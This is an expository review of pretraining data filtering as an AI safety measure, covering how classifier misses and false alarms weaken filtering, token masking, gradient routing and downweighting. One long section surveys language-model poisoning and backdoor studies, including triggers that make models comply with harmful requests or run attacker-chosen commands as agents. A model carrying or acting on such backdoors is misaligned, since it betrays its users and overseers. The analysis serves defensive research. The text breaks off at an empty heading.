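# How label errors undermine data-dependent safety interventions in pretraining

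## How training labels are used for safety, and how they go wrong

Large language models learn most of what they know during pretraining, the first stage of their development. This stage often takes the most computation and data, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A developer trains a neural network to continue text, using hundreds of billions or trillions of words, most of them from the web. Some of that text could help a reader grow a dangerous virus or break into a computer network. Several safety measures are meant to keep a model from learning such text, and all of them depend on labels that mark which text is hazardous. Even the fairly small models in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) were pretrained on about 410 million documents, too many for people to read and label. Developers therefore use a classifier,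 a program that scores each piece of text with little computation, but it misses some hazardous text and flags some harmless text.

### Why developers act on the data

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a surprise costs a lot. Pretraining minimises the average over the corpus,

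L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where N is the number of tokens and xₜ is the token at position t. After each batch of text the training program computes the gradient: for every weight in the network (the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned), the direction of change that would lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a little in those directions. The formula has no term for subject matter. A protocol for growing a pathogen and a recipe for bread count the same, token for token.

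Developers also have tools that work after pretraining. Refusal training shows the finished model examples of an assistant declining dangerous requests. Unlearning trains the model further to scramble or erase a body of knowledge. Neither works well against a determined person. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) list the known ways around them: jailbreaks (prompts built to get past a refusal), rephrased questions, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. Some unlearned models recover the knowledge even when the fine-tuning concerns an unrelated task. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) explain this weakness by arguing that pretraining produces capabilities more or less indiscriminately, that later training mostly makes them usable, and that a capability the base model already has is very hard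 to remove.

The problem is worst with open-weight models, because anyone can download and modify them. A model that never learned the material can't reproduce it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), undoing a filter often takes much more fine-tuning compute than undoing a protection added after pretraining. However, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) undid a filter with little compute in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

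They also call filtering one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classes it as a "capability limitation", along with unlearning. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained models from scratch on the rest. Such accounts are rare. O'Brien and colleagues complain that developers who mention filtering in public do not describe precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Much of the evidence therefore comes from research models and from proxy domains, which are harmless subjects, such as medicine or Spanish, that stand in for the hazardous one.

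### What a label does to the model

Document filtering drops flagged documents before training starts. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter in two stages. The first looks for 6,178 technical terms and passes any document that contains fewer than two of them, which cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents using almost no compute. The second is a small language model fine-tuned to distinguish papers on dual-use biology from other text. It reads long documents in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores too high. When the filter misses a document, the model trains on every token of it as it would on any other text. A false alarm removes the entire document, including pages that have nothing to do with the hazard. Ordinary biology loses more text this way than subjects such as law or cookery, because the term list includes "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine".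 Image filters have had side effects too. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, published in 2022, has a section on fixing bias that the data filters introduced.

Token filtering works on a finer scale, because hazardous passages often sit inside harmless documents. One of Rathi and Radford's sample texts, about a water-saving greenhouse, mentions food poisoning in a single sentence. They tested two versions of token filtering. Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens in the text as context but excludes them from the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder. Under either version, a missed token enters the loss at full weight, as a missed document does. A false alarm does less harm than in document filtering because the model loses training on only a few words, though removal also takes those words out of the context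 for the words that follow.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping the hazardous text and controlling where in the network the model stores what it learns from it. Shilov and colleagues' version sets aside a small part of each layer, about 3% of the internal units in one experiment. Flagged text runs through the whole network, but the training program sets the gradient to zero for every weight outside the set-aside part, so only that part learns. For text that the classifier labels safe with high confidence, the program switches the set-aside part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text without a confident label updates all the weights. After training, the developer sets the set-aside weights to zero, which removes the knowledge stored in them.

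Under gradient routing, the damage from a missed item depends on how the classifier missed it. If the hazardous text is left unlabelled, it updates both parts of the network, and some of what the model learns from it survives the deletion, though Cloud and colleagues found that such text tends to update the set-aside part even without a label, an effect they call absorption. If the classifier confidently labels the text safe, the set-aside part is off while the model trains on it, and every update goes into weights that the developer keeps. A false alarm sends harmless text into the part due for deletion, so the model loses roughly what it would have lost if the text had been filtered out, even though the developer has spent compute training on it.

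Downweighting is the mildest of these measures. The developer multiplies each flagged token's term in the loss by a number between zero and one, such as 0.1, so that the token still affects the weights, but less. Hazardous text that the classifier misses keeps its full effect. When the classifier flags harmless text by mistake, the model still learns from it, though less, so false positives do limited harm. But the model also still learns something from hazardous text, even when the classifier catches all of it.

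### Counting the two kinds of error

Five quantities describe the classifier's mistakes. The base rate is the share of the corpus that is hazardous. Recall is the share of hazardous text that the classifier flags, and the miss rate is one minus recall. Precision is the share of flagged text that is hazardous. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless text that the classifier flags. People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate, but the two can differ greatly when hazards are rare.

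In a hypothetical corpus of 1 trillion tokens, 0.1%, or 1 billion, are hazardous. A filter with 98% recall catches 980 million of these and misses 20 million, the equivalent of about 150 books. The missed tokens are leaked data, meaning hazardous text that the model trains on as if it were ordinary. If the filter's precision is 44%, it flags about 2.23 billion tokens in total, of which about 1.25 billion are harmless. More than half of what the filter removes is therefore harmless, but this is only about one in 800 of the corpus's harmless tokens, a false-positive rate of about 0.125%.

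With recall r, base rate π and false-positive rate φ, the relation is

precision = rπ / (rπ + φ(1 − π)).

In this formula, precision depends heavily on the base rate. A classifier with 98% recall and a 1% false-positive rate has a precision of 98% on a test set where 36% of the documents are hazardous, but about 9% on a corpus where 0.1% are. The invented example's rates, 98% and 44%, happen to match what O'Brien and colleagues measured for their term list alone. Their test set also had about 36% positives, so we should not expect the 44% to carry over to the open web.

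Developers can choose, within limits, which error to make. A classifier puts out a score, and the threshold is the score above which text counts as flagged. Lowering it catches more hazardous text and usually sweeps in more harmless text as well. O'Brien and colleagues tried a threshold of 0.5 on their second-stage classifier, which removed 2% of the documents from the last phase of training, and one of 0.0105, which removed about 5%. At the lower setting the filter throws out documents to which the classifier gives barely a 1% chance of being hazardous. Three invented settings for the trillion-token corpus show how the exchange tends to go:

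| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Hazardous tokens leaked | Harmless tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 80% | 100 million | 225 million |
| Middle | 98% | 44% | 20 million | 1.25 billion |
| Low | 99.8% | 10% | 2 million | 9 billion |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle loses about 13 harmless tokens for each extra hazardous token caught. Lowering it from middle to low loses about 430. Even so, 9 billion tokens is under 1% of this corpus, and a developer might well accept that loss, provided the lost tokens aren't all in a subject the model needs. Whether catching the last 18 million hazardous tokens justifies the loss depends on how much a model would learn from them.

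The scores don't separate the two kinds of text perfectly, so no threshold can eliminate both errors. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists some of the reasons, including the cost of labelling, the many languages on the web, and the fact that whether a text is harmful depends on its context. Rathi and Radford illustrate the role of context with the word "virus", which may be a term from virology or from computer security and can only be classified from the surrounding words.

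### The residual share

Counts of leaked tokens are hard to compare between corpora of different sizes. The residual share, f, is more useful. It is the density of hazardous data in the filtered corpus divided by its density in the unfiltered corpus, so f is 0 for a perfect filter and 1 with no filter.

It follows from recall and the base rate. Start with N tokens, of which πN are hazardous, and ignore false alarms. The filter removes rπN tokens. That leaves (1 − r)πN hazardous tokens in a corpus of (1 − πr)N, so the new density is (1 − r)π/(1 − πr). Dividing by the old density, π, gives

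f = (1 − r) / (1 − πr).

Developers usually want to train on as many tokens as before, so they replace the text that the filter removed. If the replacements come from the same stream and pass through the same filter, they have the same density of hazardous text as the rest of the filtered corpus, and f doesn't change. f also stays the same if the developer trains on some of the filtered corpus twice, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

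For a rare hazard, the denominator is almost exactly one, so f is close to the miss rate. In the trillion-token example, f is 2.002%, and counting the 1.25 billion false alarms raises it only to 2.004%. Most subjects that a developer would want to withhold are probably rare enough for this to apply. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured three ordinary subjects in a web corpus and found that astronomy made up 0.53% of it, the programming language Rust 0.22% and Chinese 0.15%.

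Their chess experiments are at the other extreme, where most of the corpus contains the target. They wanted to withhold the skill of answering a check, and 94.2% of their games contain one. Out of 1,000 games, 942 would have a check. A filter with 98% recall removes 923 of these and misses 19, which remain alongside only 58 other games. About a quarter of the surviving games contain a check, so f is 26%, thirteen times the miss rate. Reducing f to 10% would take a recall of 99.4%, and reducing it to 3% would take 99.8%. Two experiments that both report "98% recall" may therefore have left their models with very different amounts of the target, and a filter tested on a proxy domain that fills much of its corpus will look weaker than a filter with the same recall would be against a rare hazard.

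Downweighting can be placed on roughly the same scale. In Marosi and Antal's chess models, giving every in-check position a weight of 0.1 produced the same competence as keeping 10% of those positions at full weight. If that equivalence holds elsewhere, a developer who finds 98% of a rare hazard and weights it at 0.1 leaves the model with the equivalent of about 12% of the original hazardous text, 2% from the text the classifier missed and nearly 10% from the text it caught. For a routed model, f describes only the hazardous text that was not labeled, and absorption may reduce that text's effect.

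The formula gives the amount of hazardous text that remains, but not how much a model learns from it. The effect of label errors therefore depends on how the model's hazardous capability changes as f rises from zero. If capability grew in proportion to f, a filter that left 2% of the hazardous text would leave 2% of the capability, and mislabeling would be a minor problem. If the first few examples teach most of what there is to learn, the same 2% could restore most of the capability the filter was meant to remove. If a skill takes a large amount of text to acquire, it might hardly appear at all.

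## The case that a small leak defeats filtering

The most pessimistic view is that a small leak restores much of the capability a filter was meant to remove. Cloud and colleagues argued in 2024 that filtering may not be enough when labels don't cover all the data from which a harmful capability arises. Shilov and colleagues argue that accurate labels are too expensive at the size of a pretraining corpus, that hazardous passages often sit inside harmless documents, and that larger models learn more from each example. A miss rate that does little harm in a small model would then become dangerous in a large one.

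### Why some hazardous text gets through

As a rule of thumb, running a network over a token takes about a third of the computation of training on it. A classifier as large as the model would therefore add about a third to the training computation, and a developer who will add only 1% can use a classifier about 3% of the model's size. O'Brien and colleagues stayed under 1%, but their filter removed many harmless documents, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A developer may also learn only at the end of a long training run that the filter didn't work, and may then have to start again. Scale alone doesn't make these problems worse, though, because a developer who always adds 1% can use a larger classifier for a larger model.

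Passages hidden in documents on other topics are harder to deal with. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, where each article had a single topic label. Removing the articles labeled as biology left any biology in articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. When they removed those articles too, the model became worse at predicting biology text. Some of that decline may have come from losing ordinary chemistry text that helps a model predict biology, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of hidden passages.

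Cloud and colleagues tested incomplete labels directly by training a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and trying to withhold the fifth of them that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. Filtering resisted later retraining best when every such story was labeled. When some were unlabeled, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did, even after the models were retrained on 64 forest stories. In Shilov and colleagues' bilingual experiment, filtering also quickly became less effective when a little Spanish got through. Both experiments used tiny models and targets that made up a fifth of the corpus or more, a far larger share than a real hazard would. Shilov and colleagues cite research on data poisoning for evidence about large models and rare text.

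### The poisoning experiments

Data poisoning means planting text in a training corpus to change how the model behaves. A common aim is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

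They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computation efficiently. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Training each combination with three random seeds produced 72 models. To teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger, each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens.

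The attack's score was the rise in the perplexity of the model's output when the trigger was present. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, so it is high for hard-to-predict text. A rise of 50 meant the output was noticeably garbled. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard corpus for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

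Other experiments in the study gave similar results. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. As they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success tracked the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success. Further pretraining on clean text did slowly weaken the German backdoor.

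Souly and colleagues suggest that two effects roughly cancel. More clean text dilutes the poison, but a larger model learns more from each example. Their results fit this only loosely. Halving or doubling the clean text for the smaller models made little difference, so dilution was weak, and the larger models should have needed fewer poisoned documents. They may have needed fewer without the study detecting it, because it tested only three document counts and would have missed any change in the number needed between 100 and 250.

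### Extensions from 2026

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, kept the share of poisoned data fixed instead of the count. They trained five models, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using larger corpora for larger models, and added short passages favoring one company over a rival. They measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement praising the favored company than to the same statement with the names swapped. At a poison share of 0.001%, this rate shifted by 3.0 percentage points in the smallest model and 11.2 in the largest, which had seen 20 times as much poison.

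In their figures, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the effect better than their share of the data does. The 65-million-parameter model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens at a 0.01% share and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 at a 0.001% share and shifted by 11.1. Other pairs match less well. About 600,000 tokens moved a 150-million-parameter model by 16.0 points, while 520,000 moved the 1.3-billion-parameter model by only 11.2. The figures show no sign that larger models need fewer poisoned tokens to shift as much. Instruction tuning, the later training that turns a base model into an assistant, also removed most of the shift in the larger models.

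The best support for the sample-efficiency premise comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to teach models a harder behavior, running a command chosen by the attacker while working as a software agent. In their main experiment, models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same 0.1% of poison, so only model size differed. After all later training, and with the more effective of two triggers, the backdoor fired at least once in 32 attempts on 13%, 52% and 93% of prompts, respectively. The larger models either learned more from the same text or lost less of it afterwards, and Hu and colleagues favor the second explanation.

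The same study is also evidence against a universal constant for the number of poisoned documents an attack needs. In its runs, 250 documents had no effect at any model size. With 50,000 documents and the weaker trigger, the success rates at the three sizes were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, but these came from single runs and are too noisy to show a trend. Hu and colleagues measured success after a full course of clean training, which Souly and colleagues' main experiments left out, so forgetting may explain part of the gap, but the difficulty of the target behavior probably matters too. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark that poisons the fine-tuning of 12 models, found that longer target outputs were harder to implant. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviors need more data.

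### Poisoned text compared with leaked text

Shilov and colleagues describe the poisoning result as covering "malicious or mislabeled samples", but Souly and colleagues tested only malicious ones. Malicious and mislabeled samples differ in several ways that affect whether the result carries over.

All 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents teach the same association, and Graf and colleagues used just 40 short passages in each experiment, repeating them to fill the quota. By contrast, a filter that misses 250 papers on dangerous pathogens lets through 250 different texts, and a given fact may appear in only one or two of them. If a fact appears in m documents and the filter misses each one independently, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − rᵐ, where r is recall. At 98% recall, that is 2% for a fact found in one document, 18% for ten documents and 87% for a hundred. Most leaked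 facts will therefore be widely repeated ones, and the model may need to see even those several times to learn them.

Poison also tends to redirect abilities that the model already has. Pythia could write some German before poisoning linked it to a trigger. In one *PoisonForge* task, ten poisoned examples containing seven different years led models to insert 39 different years on average, most of which weren't in the poisoned examples. The models had learned about years in pretraining and needed only a cue to use them. Helping with a dangerous experiment requires knowledge that the filter was meant to keep out, and a cue can't supply that. But the retained data usually includes plenty of general biology, so a model doesn't have to learn a leaked paper's subject from nothing.

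The analogy holds up better on dilution. A trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no clean document teaches the model to respond to it differently. Adding clean text can even strengthen the trigger's effect. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every prompt included the name Michael. Trained on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 ordinary lists whose prompts had other names or none, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. The model seems to have learned from the ordinary lists that the name distinguished the odd examples. The effect vanished when the poisoned prompts had no trigger. There is no reason to expect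 leaked documents to share a trigger, so ordinary filter errors are unlikely to produce this particular effect.

Dilution matters when the clean text counteracts the poison. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much poison worsens a model's predictions on ordinary text. The damage rose roughly as a power of the poisoned share, and the exponent changed with model size and training time. In that case, the clean text directly teaches the predictions that the poison disrupts. Hazardous knowledge looks more like the trigger, because text about cooking or law doesn't contradict a method for growing a virus, however much of it there is.

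A low percentage of leaked text doesn't guarantee safety, so developers should measure the total amount that remains, not only the percentage. A larger model may also learn more from the same leak, though the main evidence is one experiment on a backdoor. The figure of 250 documents comes from a very simple behavior and doesn't carry over to broad skills, which could take far more text to learn.

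### What the view predicts

Suppose that some fixed amount of leaked text, K tokens, is enough to teach the capability whatever the size of the model. In a corpus of N tokens with base rate π, the filter leaks (1 − r)πN tokens. Keeping this below K requires

r > 1 − K/(πN).

A larger corpus therefore requires higher recall. The table uses π = 0.1% and Souly and colleagues' figure of 420,000 tokens for K, only as an illustration.

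| Corpus | Hazardous tokens | Recall needed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion | 12 million | 96.5% |
| 260 billion | 260 million | 99.84% |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 99.958% |
| 10 trillion | 10 billion | 99.9958% |

A larger K would raise the allowed miss rate in every row, but that rate would still shrink tenfold whenever the corpus grew tenfold. If larger models also learn more from each example, K falls as models grow, and the allowed miss rate shrinks faster. If capability instead depends on the residual share, there would be no such trend, and 98% recall would protect a large model as well as a small one.

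The calculation assumes that hazardous text grows in proportion to the corpus, which may not be true. There are a limited number of papers on dangerous pathogens, and a developer who already has most of them will expand the corpus mainly with other material. The amount of leaked text would then level off, unless the training run repeated that text.

On this view, the last few percent of hazardous text is also the most important to remove. Even the strictest of the three invented filter settings for the trillion-token corpus leaked 2 million tokens. With K at 420,000, all three fail, and the strictest has discarded 9 billion harmless tokens without any benefit. A smoother learning curve gives a milder version of the same prediction. If every doubling of hazardous text adds the same amount of capability, cutting the leak from 2% to 1% does as much good as removing the first half of all the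 hazardous text. If capability were proportional to the amount of text, the same cut would do only a fiftieth as much good.

In August 2026 Casper and colleagues wrote that it is unclear whether larger and more sample-efficient models need more extensive filtering, and listed the question among the open problems of open-weight safety. Hu and colleagues' main comparison varied the model and kept the corpus the same. Repeating it with naturally occurring hazardous text in place of the poison would be a good way to answer the question.

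## The case that an imperfect filter works if it catches nearly everything

All the filters that researchers have tried so far let some hazardous text through, but most of them worked. Models trained on the filtered text were worse at the withheld subject than models trained on unfiltered text, and the gap widened as the models grew. This would not have happened if a few hundred thousand leaked tokens could teach any skill. Supporters of filtering conclude that a developer doesn't need perfect labels and can instead set the threshold low, so that the classifier misses very little, and accept the loss of some harmless text.

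### Filters for dangerous subjects

O'Brien and colleagues deliberately over-filtered to reduce misses. Their strictest filter dropped every document that the term list flagged, which was 8.4% of the main corpus and 9.4% of the text for the final phase of training. The looser filters used the second-stage classifier, in one phase or both, to keep some of the flagged documents. The researchers trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the output of each filter and another on unfiltered text, then tested all five on the biology part of WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge closely related to weapons work.

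A model can beat chance on WMDP without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, and three other language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues left those 405 out of their main test. In a second test, they hid the list of options and checked which answer the model gave the highest probability. The general score below averages four standard tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

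| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Hazardous, options shown | Hazardous, options hidden | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Term list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filtered models scored close to chance with the options hidden. When the options were shown, they kept between half and two-thirds of the unfiltered model's margin over chance, though part of that may be test-taking skill. General scores hardly changed. The filters also produced similar results, even though the term list alone removed nearly twice as much of the final-phase text as the two stages together. With only one model per filter, a difference of a point or two means little, but nothing here suggests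 that the exact threshold was critical.

The filtered models also resisted adversarial fine-tuning, in which someone with access to the weights tries to restore the missing capability. The attack ran for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on the withheld subject. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with post-training safeguards did. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid one of those safeguards, but it did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the withheld subject. Filtering did not, however, stop a model from using a hazardous passage in its prompt.

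Chen and colleagues got a smaller effect. Their filter for weapons-related text cut accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. Scores on prose, code, general knowledge and ordinary chemistry and biology did not drop significantly. The effect may be smaller partly because Chen and colleagues chose a threshold at which no harmless skill suffered, whereas O'Brien and colleagues prioritized catching hazardous text. The choice of test may also contribute, since tests that include guessable questions understate what a filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still answered 49% to 57% of such questions correctly.

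For one of their filters, Chen and colleagues added a second check by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their best classifier on synthetic test documents. The filter backfired, and the resulting model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A classifier's test score is therefore a poor guide to how filtering will affect a model.

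### Medicine as a stand-in

Neither study varied the quality of the labels, but Rathi and Radford did, using models small enough to train many times. Models of that size show no real skill at dangerous tasks, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a proxy and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, the closest domain. Their definition of medicine included symptoms, treatments, human physiology and viruses, but not public health, psychiatry or non-medical genetics. They trained models at six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, on educational web pages. When trained on ordinary web text, even the largest models did poorly on medical tests without any filtering.

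Token filtering needs a label for every token. Rathi and Radford produced these with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. They picked out 600 medical features in an existing model and labeled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then added neighboring tokens with weaker activation, so that the whole of a phrase such as "insert the catheter" would count. Finally, they trained a much smaller classifier to imitate these labels and used it to score the whole corpus. Both the labeling and the classifier make mistakes, so every result in the study comes from an imperfect filter.

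The study compared filters by compute slowdown, which is the compute used to train the filtered model divided by the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. Loss masking also beat document filtering, though the model may still learn something from the medical words left in its context.

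These ratios can be converted to model sizes, because compute grows with the square of model size when the amount of training text grows in step with the number of parameters. A slowdown of 30 therefore puts the filtered model level with an unfiltered one of about 330 million parameters, and a slowdown of 7,000 with one of about 22 million. The smallest unfiltered model in the series had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000 figure appears to depend on extending a fitted line beyond the data, and "in the thousands" is a safer reading.

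Filtering also made the models worse at medical tasks. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored near chance. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities held steady, though token filtering lowered their biology scores slightly. Token-filtered models answered open-ended health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model named the bacterium and contaminated food. The document-filtered model said that food was involved but named the wrong germs. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media.

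Token removal was also the hardest filter to undo. Fine-tuning a token-filtered model until it matched the unfiltered model's loss on medical text took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, a leading unlearning method. For document filtering, the factor was only 1.5. The absolute amounts are small, though. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) repeated the medical experiment at about 1 billion parameters and found that a document-filtered model caught up on medical text after 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning and a token-filtered one after 230,000. These figures are based on how well a model predicts medical prose, which can recover much sooner than its knowledge of particular facts.

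### How the effect changes with model size

Rathi and Radford's most important finding for this debate is that the slowdown grew with scale. The reason lies in the slopes of two curves. Suppose that an unfiltered model's medical loss falls with training compute C as A·C^(−α), and a filtered model's as B·C^(−β), where β is smaller than α because the filtered model learns medicine more slowly. The filtered model then matches an unfiltered one trained with compute C′, where A·C′^(−α) = B·C^(−β). Solving for C′ gives the slowdown:

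C / C′ = (B/A)^(1/α) · C^(1 − β/α).

The exponent on C is positive whenever β is below α, so the slowdown keeps growing with compute as long as both curves hold. If β were half of α, a hundred times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger.

In that example, C′ would also grow tenfold. The filtered model falls further behind the unfiltered one, but it still gets better at medicine as it grows. A large slowdown is good evidence that the filter works, but it doesn't show that the model stays below a fixed level of danger, which a developer worried about weapons needs to know.

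*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the trend. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, withholding specialist texts on subjects such as virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. In their 800-million-parameter experiments, each subject made up about 0.25% of the corpus, which is far closer to the share a real hazard would have than medicine's share of educational web text is. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with scale on the withheld subjects and stayed small on the rest. But they labeled each text by the collection it belonged to, so the labels had no classifier errors. When they labeled only part of the data, filtering worked much less well.

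Rathi and Radford's results are evidence against the idea that a small, fixed number of leaked tokens is enough for any capability. At the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, their largest model would have trained on about 36 billion tokens. If a fifth of these were medical and the filter missed a tenth of the medical ones, over 700 million medical tokens would have got through, more than a thousand times the amount of poison in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Yet the model did no better than chance on medical exams. Many of the missed tokens were probably stray words, which teach less than whole explanations. Even so, learning medicine clearly takes far more text than learning to produce gibberish after a trigger.

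### Making the labels worse on purpose

To see how much label quality matters, Rathi and Radford flipped each label from their best classifier between medical and harmless with probability r. They then trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the result.

If the classifier's accuracy is a, a final label can be right in two ways. The classifier was right and the label stayed as it was, which has probability a(1 − r), or the classifier was wrong and the flip corrected it, which has probability r(1 − a). The error rate is whatever remains:

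error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a) = (1 − a) + r(2a − 1).

With an accuracy of 0.89, the error rate is 0.11 + 0.78r, where r is the fraction of labels flipped. The error rate is 11% with no flips, about 19% when r is 10%, and 50% when r is 50%, at which point the labels are random. The 11% counts disagreements with the autoencoder's labels, which also contain mistakes, so the true error rate with no flips could be higher or lower.

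The damage rose steeply at first and then leveled off. The compute slowdown fell roughly as a power of the error rate, so each doubling of the error rate divides the slowdown by the same factor. Going from 11% to 22% does as much proportional harm as going from 22% to 44%. Rathi and Radford accept that filtering is highly sensitive to label noise. If the power law also holds below 11%, halving the error rate would bring an equally large proportional gain, but they had no labels accurate enough to test that.

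If the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of text, flipping 10% of the labels raises the miss rate from 11% to 19% and the false-positive rate by the same amount. Because the experiment raises both rates at once, it can't show which kind of error caused the damage. The errors also fall at random on single tokens, whereas a real classifier is more likely to miss whole passages of a kind it doesn't recognize.

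Two of their other experiments support the same conclusion. In one, they built filters from a series of classifiers, each set to flag exactly 20% of the tokens, and the more accurate classifiers gave better results. In the other, they left all the medical text in for the first 40% of training, then turned on the filter. The slowdown fell by about a factor of ten. The model was still behind an unfiltered one, but most of the benefit of filtering was lost.

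### Flagging more text

Rathi and Radford propose compensating for bad labels by flagging far more text and training a larger model. They argue that a low threshold removes nearly all of the hazardous text but only part of the harmless text, and that a big enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left.

Suppose a hypothetical filter flags 90% of a rare hazard and 5% of everything else, and lowering its threshold might raise these figures to 99% and 30%. The change would cut the remaining hazardous text by 90% and the remaining harmless text by about a quarter. If the developer then refilled the corpus to its original length from the same filtered source, the hazard's share of the corpus would fall from about 10.5% of its unfiltered level to 1.4%. This sevenfold reduction is smaller than the tenfold one implied by the miss rate alone, because the refill also adds some hazardous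 text that the filter missed.

They tested this with loss masking on models of up to 521 million parameters, varying the threshold to change the share of tokens flagged. With enough scale, flagging more tokens brought the models closer to the ideal of predicting medical text poorly and everything else well. But at any given size, heavier filtering also made the models worse on both medical and other text. The benefit therefore goes to developers who can afford to train a larger model to get the same general ability.

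This sweep used their best classifier throughout, so it did not show that a lower threshold can rescue a poor classifier or one with flipped labels, although they conclude that bad classifiers can make good filters. Whether it would work depends on where the errors occur. A lower threshold catches hazardous text that the classifier was unsure about, but it misses hazardous text confidently scored as harmless unless the developer is willing to discard nearly everything. No threshold would correct random flips made after scoring.

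They had more direct success training the classifier on coarse labels. Instead of using the autoencoder, they had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whole sentences or documents and gave every token the label of its sentence or document. Filters built this way were only slightly worse, though the gap grew with model size. A developer could therefore build a token filter for a subject that has no token-level labels.

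A further experiment tested whether a good classifier can learn from a bad one. Researchers trained weak classifiers on top of a 13-million-parameter model, used them to label fresh text, and trained a stronger classifier on those labels. The stronger classifier outperformed its weak teacher on tokens but did consistently worse on documents. The experiment doesn't establish why, but one possible reason is that a document yields a single label while a page of tokens yields hundreds, so random mistakes, though not systematic ones, have more chance to cancel out.

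### What false alarms cost

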